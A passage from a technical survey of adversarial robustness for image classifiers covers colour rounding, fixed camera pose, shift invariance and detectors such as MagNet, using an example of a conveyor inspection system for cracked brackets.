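Rounding pixels to evenly spaced levels can erase the difference between classes, because the levels don't depend on the pixel values in the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of single-pixel images whose value is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1, while rounding to 0.6 or 1 would keep them distinct.

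They therefore tested codebooks, which are lists of allowed pixel values (codewords) chosen to suit the data. For colour images, each codeword is a whole colour rather than a separate level of red, green or blue. Their density-based algorithm builds a codebook of k codewords as follows:

1. Collect the pixels of all the training images in a set P.
2. For each possible pixel value v, estimate its density, h[v] = Σ ρ(p, v), summed over all pixels p in P. The function ρ measures similarity. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 if the two values are identical and 0 otherwise, so h[v] is simply the number of times v occurs.
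3. Add the value with the highest density to the codebook.
4. Remove from P every pixel within a distance r of that value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are k codewords.

When the system is in use, it replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. Step 4 keeps the codewords apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to change which codeword replaces a pixel.

The fitted codebooks hardly improved on even spacing. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46.9% with 300 colours, and the GTSRB network reached 76.7% with 500 colours and retraining. The team also tried k-medoids, a clustering method that picks codewords to minimise the total distance from the pixels to their nearest codeword. It made a noticeable difference only on Fashion-MNIST, where it raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 71.5% to 73.6%, while rounding to black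 and white had lowered it to 66.5%.

Neither method suits photographs, because their colours form no separate clusters. The CIFAR-10 training images contain about four million different colours, which shade into one another. The most common are greys, so the density-based algorithm chooses mostly greys as codewords, and these represent vivid colours badly. Using few codewords removes information the network needs, but using many makes it easy for an attacker to push pixels from one codeword to the next.

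### When rounding provably works

Chen and colleagues call the missing property separability, meaning that pixel values form clusters so far apart that no permitted change can move a pixel from one to another. They analyse an idealised model in which this holds. Each image starts as a skeleton in which every pixel equals one of k true codewords, which are equally common and at least a distance Γ apart. Random noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8.

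Given enough training pixels, the density-based algorithm finds codewords that each lie within a small distance ν of a true one. The theorem requires ν to be less than Γ/16, and it covers any attack with a budget of up to 5ν. To see why such an attack fails, add up everything that can separate an attacked pixel from its proper codeword:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{2}{16}\Gamma}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{5}{16}\Gamma}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{16}\Gamma}_{\text{codeword error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Gamma.$$

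Because ν is strictly less than Γ/16, the true total is below half the gap, so the pixel is still closest to its own codeword. After rounding, the attacked image is identical to the unattacked one. The network only needs to classify correctly when codewords are off by up to ν, a fifth of the attacker's budget.

For a budget of 8/255, the codewords would have to be at least 26 brightness levels apart, with every natural pixel within about three levels of one of them. No ordinary photograph meets these conditions, though MNIST comes much closer. With codewords at 0 and 1, the theorem would hold for budgets up to about 0.31, but the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes violate its assumption about noise.

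For real images, Chen and colleagues replaced the theorem with a certificate that checks one image at a time. If a pixel lies at distance s from its nearest codeword, an attacker with budget ε can move it only to codewords less than s + 2ε from its original value. The program lists the reachable codewords for each pixel, forms an image from every possible combination, and runs the network on each image. If the network labels all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed.

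At ε = 0.1, this method certified 96.43% of 10,000 MNIST test digits, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method, which was much more complicated. It certified 24.96% at 0.2 and only 4.31% at 0.3, although accuracy under BPDA at 0.3 was above 97%. Most of that gap arises because there are too many possible images to check. In a typical digit, 47 pixels can switch between black and white, which gives about 140 trillion images. The program reached no answer for 95.67% of the digits and found an actual error in 0.02%. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture with 300 codewords, the number of images to check is 684 digits long.

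### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly combined rounding with something else. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) compares plain rounding with Floyd–Steinberg dithering as defences for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, against ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by at most 3/255. Floyd–Steinberg dithering is a printing technique that passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours so that the average brightness of an area stays about the same. The table shows classification accuracy on photographs. SIA is an attack designed to keep working when the image is changed before classification.

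| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% | – |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering to 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| Blur alone | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |

The tests of plain rounding used only attackers who did not know about it, so its scores are no better evidence than those of Xu and colleagues. The informed attack accounted for the dithering and passed gradients straight through it, but its description does not mention the blur. An attacker can differentiate blur exactly, yet accuracy with blur alone fell by only 2.4 points. An attack that also accounted for the blur might considerably lower the two scores in the last column that involve blur.

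Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, built a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten and rounds it to the next prime number above or below, with secret bits determining which. The detector compares an image's neighbours among rounded images with its neighbours in the network's internal representation. It was 84% to 90% accurate against attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits. Keeping a key like this secret is normal in security, but the result does not cover an attacker who extracts the key from a device.

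The rounding in that detector is too fine to erase perturbations the way two-level rounding does. At a scale of 10,000, the paper's example, the widest gap between neighbouring primes is smaller than the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary 256-level image.

Some systems round learned features instead of pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) studies networks that convert an image into a sequence of entries from a learned codebook. Its attacks passed gradients through the rounding step unchanged, as BPDA does, and were nearly always strongest when progress was measured on the features before rounding. Other systems round the numbers inside the network to save memory. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that this rounding weakened attacks that make small changes to many pixels, but not attacks that use a conspicuous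 patch. It attributes part of the effect to distorted gradients, which is a reason to repeat the test with BPDA.

### Images that could meet the condition

Reducing the number of colours is most promising for printed text, barcodes and simple symbols, since they consist of dark ink on light paper. On inputs that were already purely black and white, the classifiers with rounding in *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) kept their full clean accuracy at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.3. But a scanner produces grey pixels wherever the edge of a letter crosses a pixel, and an attacker who can edit the scan before rounding can flip those near the rounding threshold. Doubling the scanning resolution halves the share of pixels that lie on edges, although it doubles their number.

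The condition applies to the pixels in the image, not the inks on the object. Road signs use only a handful of colours, but GTSRB photographs show them in sun, shade and rain, which change the pixel colours, and rounding helped adversarially trained networks very little. Printed symbols under a fixed lamp in a closed housing would come much closer to meeting the condition.

An engineer can check this before training by counting how many values in a sample of natural images lie within ε of a cut-off. If an image has none, rounding removes every permitted perturbation of it. The conveyor belt's values of 198 to 202 are about 70 levels above the middle of the scale, where two-level rounding has its cut-off, so this rounding would remove all the off-distribution directions in the belt pixels at any realistic ℓ∞ budget.

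The bracket is more difficult. A crack that darkens the metal by 77 levels survives two-level rounding if the metal is at 180, because the crack is at 103, below the cut-off. If the metal is at 230, the crack is at 153, and rounding erases it. The operator could move the cut-off to suit the metal, but an attacker could then flip pixels in grain or shadows with values near the new cut-off. As with the black-and-white digits that Balkanski and colleagues attacked, rounding doesn't protect against someone who can change a few pixels completely, for example with a pen.

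## Does fixing the pose, viewpoint or lighting help?

The holder, camera and lamp over the conveyor restrict which scenes the camera can record, whereas rounding restricts the values a pixel can take. Restricting the scenes could exclude views that the classifier gets wrong even when no pixels have been altered. It might also simplify the rest of the task enough for a network to learn robustness to pixel perturbations.

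### What free pose does to an ordinary classifier

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of an object's range of poses an ImageNet classifier can handle. The team bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, which were 20 vehicles and 10 street objects such as traffic lights. On ordinary views of these models against a plain background, Google's Inception-v3 network was 83.23% accurate, slightly better than its 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. The team then placed each object at random positions, distances and rotations. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of these images correctly.

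This figure covers many views that nobody would normally photograph, including buses lying on their roofs and objects far from the camera. Alcorn and colleagues themselves describe labeling an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

Another of their tests is closer to the problem of a loose holder. They started from poses the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians across the objects.

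| Setting changed | Random values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

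The starting poses were random poses that the network classified correctly, so many were probably near the edge of a region of correct answers. An engineer can choose a pose near the middle of such a region, where the margins should be wider.

AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, also mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled with high confidence, but this is only slightly above its 99.67% error rate on random poses.

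The team repeated the random poses under bright, medium and dark lighting, and for the median object the highest and lowest accuracies differed by only 2.29 points. But accuracy was near 3%, which left little room for a difference to appear, so the test doesn't show whether constant lighting helps once the pose is fixed.

Retraining AlexNet on misclassified poses cut its error on random poses of the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but the error on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. This is a poor result for a general-purpose classifier, which has to classify new objects all the time. The conveyor carries one known bracket design, which is much closer to the case where retraining worked.

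### Training on difficult viewpoints

Later methods did better on unfamiliar objects. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) adapted the min-max problem of adversarial training to camera viewpoints. The attacker changes three numbers for the camera's rotation and three for its position, without editing pixels directly.

For each training object, the team fitted a neural radiance field, a small network that learns an object's appearance from pictures and can render it from new angles. They then searched for the regions of camera positions that caused the most errors, and described these regions as a mixture of 15 normal distributions. They trained the classifier on images from those regions together with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using a distribution for each object instead of a single worst view made the classifier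 less likely to memorise a few bad angles.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, and on the worst viewpoints the search found for objects left out of training. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how to combine them.

| Training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst viewpoints |
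|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus common views of the objects | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| Plus worst-case views | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, whereas adversarial training against pixel perturbations usually lowers it. But the gains on real objects were small. On photographs from videos of everyday objects, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 81.4% to 86.9% for cameras and from 76.3% to 76.7% for shoes. On ObjectNet, which includes objects in uncommon poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. The training objects were all synthetic, with only about nine per class.

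In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) put together a much larger set of 4.6 million images showing nearly 95,000 objects from many sides, most of them real. They used it to retrain CLIP models, which label an image by comparing it with written descriptions. During training, they picked out the views of each object whose internal representations were farthest from the object's average, and moved those representations closer to the average.

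One mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7% on synthetic images from difficult viewpoints, and from 48.5% to 56.9% on real photographs of objects in unusual poses. The synthetic result may overstate the improvement, because the test images appear to come from the same collection of synthetic objects that the training set drew on. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 77.0% to 69.0%.

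Even with the best of these methods, a classifier makes many mistakes when the viewpoint can vary. If the holder works, the conveyor camera never takes images from those viewpoints.

### Errors inside a known range

Keeping the camera within a known range would be enough if networks failed only on views outside their training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, using a dataset whose limits they knew exactly. They rendered about half a million images from 3D models in 11 categories, with 40 models per category and 1,000 random camera and lighting settings per model. Every object had the same plain material and the same background.

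Ten numbers describe the camera in each image, one for its field of view and three each for its position, the point it is aimed at and its upward direction. Each image also has one to four lamps, with 11 numbers per lamp for position, direction, size and colour. The team drew all of these at random from fixed ranges for both the training and test images.

They then looked for errors near correctly classified images with an evolutionary method that they call CMA-Search. For the camera, it works as follows:

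1. Start from the camera settings of an image that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw several nearby settings from a normal distribution, render an image for each and classify it.
3. Stop if the network mislabels any of them.
4. Otherwise, shift and reshape the distribution towards the settings that most reduced the network's confidence in the right label, and return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

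The search only accepts settings within the training range and doesn't alter pixels directly. The table orders the networks by their accuracy on new images of the training objects. The changes are averages, expressed as percentages of the permitted range.

| Network | Accuracy | Camera search succeeded | Camera change | Lighting search succeeded | Lighting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
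| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled (a transformer) | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

A camera shift of 1.83% is small. If the percentage refers to the 16-unit width of the space the camera could occupy, the shift is about 0.3 units. For a camera four units from the object, that turns the view by at most four degrees.

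The success rates are less surprising, because ResNet18 was wrong on a quarter of all images in the range, so 15 random images would include at least one error about 99% of the time. The rates also follow clean accuracy closely, with the camera search succeeding least often against the most accurate network and most often against the weakest ones. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time within its range might be much harder to defeat this way, but none of these networks was nearly that accurate.

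The range was also very wide, with the camera on any side of the object, any way up, and lamps of any colour. The experiment shows that knowing the limits of a distribution isn't enough for safety, but it doesn't test limits as narrow as those a holder would impose.

The errors were spread fairly evenly over the camera positions and lighting, with no clear region where the networks failed. If an operator fixed the camera somewhere within that range and kept the same network, the error rate would probably stay about the same. Narrowing the range helps if the operator then retrains the network on many images from the narrower range.

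Fixing the pose or viewpoint could make a large difference because the same number of images would cover the remaining variation more densely. With ten camera settings free to vary, 1,000 images of an object cover only about two values of each setting in every combination, even with fixed lighting. If the holder leaves three small movements free, 1,000 images cover ten values of each.

### How much data each extra dimension costs

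Madan and colleagues studied the effect of dimension directly, using an artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, drawn at random from between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. Any single number is enough to tell the classes apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, and a decision tree finds it easily.

For most training set sizes, CMA-Search found a misclassified point within the correct class's range from nearly every starting point, even though the neural networks were more than 99% accurate. The networks started to become robust to the search above a critical number of training examples. That number grew almost 100-fold when d rose from 20 to 100, and at d = 500, 10 million examples were not enough.

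A linear classifier, which adds up the inputs multiplied by weights and compares the total with a threshold, shows why dimension could matter so much. Suppose the threshold lies halfway between the averages of the two classes. The worst point in the first class sets each input to 10 or −10, whichever raises the total. The classifier gets this point right only if

$$\sum_i |w_i| < 1.5 \sum_i w_i,$$

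which means that most of the weight must be positive. If the weights follow a normal distribution, their average has to be at least 0.63 times their standard deviation, whatever the dimension. But for 99% accuracy on random points, an average of 0.20 standard deviations is enough at d = 20, 0.09 at d = 100 and 0.04 at d = 500. As the dimension grows, a classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs while its weights are closer and closer to random.

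This would also explain why the starting weights mattered, since weights start out random with an average near zero. Madan and colleagues took a robust network trained on 100,000 examples with d = 20 and retrained it, changing either the data or the starting weights. With new data, the search succeeded from only 8% of starting points, but with new starting weights it succeeded from 99%. The network's robustness therefore depended on the chance choice of its starting weights, and the critical number of examples is less definite than the averages suggest.

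Adding 20,000 misclassified points to 100,000 ordinary ones did not help at d = 100. The team found the misclassified points only once, before retraining, so this result does not fully test adversarial training.

These results suggest that robustness requires less data when fewer things vary. They support using a holder that removes most of the bracket's movements, with two reservations. The networks in the artificial problem received the varying numbers directly, while an image classifier receives thousands of pixels that depend on them in a complicated way. Madan and colleagues could also still attack networks trained on five-dimensional data, so having few dimensions doesn't guarantee robustness.

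### Does an upright image leave room for pixel robustness?

The searches above move the camera or the object. An attacker who edits the file changes pixels instead, and fixing the pose doesn't reduce the number of pixels. Fixing the pose could still help indirectly if a network is easier to make robust to pixel perturbations when it doesn't have to recognise rotated objects.

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) compared networks that had to handle only upright CIFAR-10 images with ones that had to handle every rotation in the plane of the picture. All of them used the VGG16 convolutional design. The attack in the last column was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, on upright images.

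| Training | Clean accuracy, upright | Clean accuracy, any rotation | Robust accuracy, upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, upright images | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, all rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, upright images | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, all rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Gradual adversarial, all rotations | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

With ordinary training, the restriction to upright images gave no protection at this budget. With adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 12 points.

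Nearly all of that gain came from clean accuracy. Of the upright images that each adversarially trained network classified correctly before the attack, the network trained only on upright images still classified 56% correctly after it, and the network trained on all rotations 60%. The restriction made the images easier to recognise, but the attack was about as likely to succeed on a correctly classified image as it was without the restriction.

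The network trained on all rotations could probably also have done better. Kamath and colleagues trained another network in stages, starting with ordinary training on rotated images and then increasing the range of rotations and the perturbation budget together. This narrowed the gap in robust accuracy from 12 points to under 8. A larger network might narrow it further, since 54.6% clean accuracy suggests that VGG16 had difficulty with the combined task.

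Even upright CIFAR-10 images show ships and dogs from many sides, at many distances and in all kinds of light, so the comparison removes only one of the movements that a holder would prevent. Fixing the rest might improve clean accuracy much more, and robust accuracy with it.

Kamath and colleagues found the trade-off in ordinary training too, at smaller perturbation budgets. As they widened the range of rotations in the training images, robustness to small ℓ∞ perturbations fell steadily, and the decision boundary moved closer to the test images. Networks designed to handle rotation showed the same pattern, as did networks trained with random sideways shifts.

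They also prove a trade-off for an artificial problem. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features each carry a little information in a pattern that rotation rearranges. If a classifier has accuracy 1 − η on rotated inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$1-\frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}.$$

If a classifier is 99% accurate on rotated inputs, this formula limits its accuracy under attack to 34% when p is 0.6, and only to 95% when p is 0.95. But the formula gives little reason to fix the pose, because an attacker succeeds by slightly shifting the weak features, which are just as weak in upright inputs.

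### The cost of ignoring position

Most image networks are built to give the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture, a property called shift invariance. With a fixed camera and holder, the bracket is always in the same place, so this property may seem unnecessary. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that it can also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

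Their simplest example has two plain grey images, one with a single white dot and the other with a single black dot in the same position. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, a classifier that uses only the value at the dot's position can put its boundary at 0, and an attacker has to change either image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 to reach it.

A linear classifier that must give the same answer for every position of the dot has to weight all pixels equally, so it can use only the total brightness. An attacker can remove the difference by darkening each of the d pixels by 1/d. The ℓ2 length of that change is

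$$\sqrt{d \times \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

or about 0.03 for a grey-scale image of 32 × 32 pixels. The altered image looks exactly like the original. Singla and colleagues prove that an idealised convolutional network of infinite width learns this same boundary, and real convolutional networks in their experiment were about as fragile as the formula predicts.

A classifier can be fully shift-invariant without having this weakness. Two images with dots of opposite colour are at least √2 apart, wherever the dots are. A shift-invariant classifier that finds the most similar dot image, with the dot in any position, would therefore withstand every change shorter than 0.7, at any image size. The weakness comes from the boundary the network learns, as in the earlier examples where a nearest-neighbour rule was robust and a trained network was not.

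Singla and colleagues varied how shift-invariant one network design was on MNIST by wrapping the image around at its edges by different amounts. The network gave a digit the same label after a shift 18% of the time with no wrapping and 98% of the time with the most wrapping. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

Comparisons between standard networks showed a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet predicted the same label after an image was shifted only 35% of the time, while several ResNets did so more than 75% of the time. AlexNet was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the MNIST experiment. None of the networks was adversarially trained, and the attacks used only ten steps of PGD.

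Shift invariance can increase or decrease robustness, depending on the data. When the two classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, fooling a convolutional network took perturbations of average length 0.27, compared with 0.13 for a fully connected one. When the classes consisted of random patterns, the average was 0.03 for the convolutional network and 0.11 for the fully connected one. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of two waves of the same frequency, so it adds no new dimensions to the data, whereas the shifted copies of a random pattern span the whole space. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when it adds dimensions and so brings the classes closer together.

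They suggest removing invariances that a task doesn't need. This is tricky on the conveyor because the bracket's outline stays in one place, but a crack can appear anywhere on its surface. Without shift invariance, a classifier would have to learn to recognize cracks separately at each position, which would require many more pictures of cracked brackets. The classifier could safely lose shift invariance for features that never move, such as the screw holes, and keep it for cracks.

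### What pixel robustness costs when the pose is free

Conversely, adversarial training against pixel perturbations can make networks less robust to changes in pose. Kamath and colleagues found that training with larger pixel perturbations made networks less consistent under rotations and shifts. *Omniview-Tuning* includes a similar result for LLaVA, which describes pictures in words. The researchers replaced its image network with one adversarially trained against pixel perturbations. On ordinary photographs, the share of descriptions that named the right object fell from 44.1% to 41.9%. It fell further on real photographs of unusual poses, from 46.4% to 36.1%, and on synthetic images from difficult viewpoints, from 20.4% to 8.7%.

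This loss of accuracy is serious for a robot or a car, but a system with a reliable holder can accept it, because the images on which accuracy falls most never reach the classifier. The clearest benefit of a fixed pose for pixel robustness may be that the operator can use adversarial training with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### How tight the holder has to be

A real holder can't keep the pose exactly fixed, because brackets vary slightly in size and the camera mount vibrates. Alcorn and colleagues and Madan and colleagues found small displacements that caused errors, but these can't serve as tolerances, because both teams used classifiers trained on a wide range of poses. A classifier trained on one pose could be more sensitive to a small displacement, because it has seen few of them.

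The operator can measure this sensitivity directly by photographing a bracket at about 1,000 combinations of position along the belt, position across it and rotation. Repeating this at a few levels of lamp brightness multiplies the work. That is still feasible for a single bracket design, but would not be for the 30 objects and unlimited poses of the 2019 study. The classifier could still fail at positions between those photographed, and only a proof covering every position in the range could rule that out.

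The test photographs should include the most extreme positions the holder allows, since someone loading the brackets can choose any of them. A strip of tape under one edge would tilt a bracket by a degree or two, perhaps enough to change how a crack reflects light and make it look like sound metal. If the test photographs reveal such a position, the operator can tighten the holder or add pictures of that position to the training set.

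Changing the part itself is another option. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 recognised ball-like objects far more reliably across poses than the vehicles and street objects, presumably because a ball looks much the same from every side. A manufacturer could make a bracket symmetrical, so that it looks the same either way round, or give it a matt finish to reduce glare. Both changes remove variation before the camera records the image, and they also apply to an attacker who can only submit genuine brackets.

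## Can a system reject or repair images that look unlike its expected inputs?

A holder limits what the camera can photograph, but an attacker who edits the file can still submit any picture. The software can check whether each image resembles the ones the camera normally takes. A detector rejects images that look too unusual. A repair step, which many papers call purification, uses a model of normal images to replace each input with a similar but more likely image, then passes that to the classifier. Either method would restrict the attacker to images like those the camera normally takes, without an engineer having to define the restriction by hand. Both did well in early tests but much worse against attackers who knew about them.

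### A detector that relied on black borders

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. One detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis. Adversarial MNIST digits were easy to detect because they had much larger values than natural digits along the last components, the directions in which natural digits vary least.

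Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between natural and adversarial MNIST images to the border pixels. Each digit is centred on a black background, so these pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist mainly of border pixels and account for less than 10^−30 of the variance. An ordinary attack changes the border pixels slightly along with the rest, which makes them unlike those of any natural digit. The same test showed no difference on CIFAR-10, where the photographs have no such border.

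The detector relied on a real constraint in the data, and enforcing that constraint blocks changes in some off-distribution directions, as overwriting the belt pixels does on the conveyor. But an attacker can satisfy the constraint by leaving the image border unchanged. The detector missed Carlini and Wagner's attack when they restricted it to the leading principal components.

A fully connected network that received only the 25 leading components was nearly three times as hard to fool as one that received all 784, but it was still easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network. Projecting the images onto the leading components did not make a convolutional network more robust.

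### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Several of the other detectors were neural networks trained to tell natural images from adversarial ones. To attack such a detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function that has one extra label, "adversarial". If Z_F(x) are the classifier's scores for its N labels, and Z_D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the merged scores are

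$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

The extra label has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image. A standard attack that aims for one of the ordinary labels therefore has to fool both networks at once. On MNIST, one detector caught 98% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. The attack on both networks always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for a network without a detector.

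Another detector, based on kernel density estimation, comes closest to testing whether an image looks typical. It measures how close the network's internal representation of an image is to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original photographs. The detector did help on MNIST, where it raised the average length of a successful perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice the changes.

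The detector that was hardest to evade on CIFAR-10 switched off random neurons and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same, rather than modeling normal images. Evading it took perturbations about five times as large as those needed to fool the network alone, but they were still invisible.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, given unlimited computing time, letting a classifier reject strange images instead of labelling them correctly at most doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand.

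Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance ε on an image if it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and if it either refuses or correctly labels every image within ε of the original. Such a detector can be converted into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

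Suppose an attacker has moved a natural image x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x itself is at most ε/2 from the input and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also at most ε/2 from the input, so it is at most ε from x. Since the detector accepted that image and is robust at ε, its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long to run on a real network. Tramèr argues that the result still matters, because the conversion needs no new training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. (Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues and by Prach and Lampert also suggest that data is the tighter limit.) An impressive detector therefore implies an equally impressive classifier, which we can compare with the best ones known.

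For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier known to Tramèr scored 30%. The reported results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied classifiers more robust than any then known. One was the feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues, which implied 67% on ImageNet at a budget where the best classifier reached 54%. Most of these detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, so it is more likely that their scores were inflated than that all 12 were real advances. Certified defences, whose scores can't be inflated by a weak attack, fit the factor of two closely. One detector has a certified robust accuracy of 37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and one classifier has 39% at 4/255.

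The conveyor frames show where the factor of two comes from. A frame with a hairline crack and the same frame without it were about 1.65 apart in ℓ2 distance, so no classifier can be robust on both once the attacker can reach the midpoint, 0.83 from each. A detector could reject the midpoint and everything else between the two frames, so in principle it could stay robust until the attacker's budget reached 1.65, enough to remove the crack completely.

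Tramèr's proof makes no assumption about the images, so it also holds for restricted distributions. Against small perturbations, restricting the inputs makes detection easier only if it would also make robust classification easier at half the perturbation size. But the proof covers only perturbations up to a fixed size, and a photograph of a shoe, or of a bracket lying on its side, differs from every normal image by more than that. A plain classifier must still label such a photograph "pass" or "reject", whereas a detector can refuse to classify it, so a narrow model of normal images is a clear advantage in these cases.

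### False alarms on the conveyor

Suppose the camera photographs 50,000 brackets a day and an attacker tampers with ten of the frames. A detector catches 90% of tampered frames and wrongly rejects 1% of normal ones, the false-alarm rate at which Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting results. Each day it would raise about 500 false alarms and nine real ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 5,600.

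Most published detectors, including feature squeezing, are far from reliably rejecting images unlike their expected inputs. Carlini and Wagner trained a detector that reads a network's internal layers, and it caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. When the attacker used a stronger attack but still did not know about the detector, the detector caught 81% of the examples and rejected 28% of normal images.

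Unlike most researchers, the operator of a conveyor has an almost unlimited supply of normal frames. If a detector raised no alarm on about 17,000 independent frames, a third of a day's production, the operator could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 5,600. But the frames would not be fully independent, because brackets from one morning share a lamp, a lens and perhaps a batch of steel. A new batch with a shinier finish could set off hundreds of alarms in an hour. If the operator then loosened the threshold, an attacker would also have more ways to avoid detection.

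A false alarm does little harm if the line diverts the bracket for a person to inspect. But an attacker who wants to stop production, rather than get bad parts passed, can do so by making ordinary frames look odd enough for the system to flag.

### Repair with autoencoders and GANs

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined detection with repair. Both parts use autoencoders trained only on normal images, so they should reconstruct normal images well and strange ones badly. The system handles each input as follows:

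1. Reconstruct the image and measure how far the reconstruction is from the input. Refuse the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.
2. On CIFAR-10, also compare the classifier's outputs for the input and for its reconstruction, and refuse the image if they differ too much.
3. If the image passes, give the classifier the reconstruction instead of the original.

Step 1 is meant to catch large perturbations and step 3 to remove small ones. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of 5,000 normal images would exceed it, which means about five images determined each threshold.

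MagNet refused or correctly labelled at least 92.0% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. For most MNIST attacks, the figure was over 99%. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew which autoencoder was repairing the images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about zero. Meng and Chen then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which brought accuracy back to about 81%. This is roughly what we would expect if the attacker guessed the right autoencoder one time in eight and otherwise failed.

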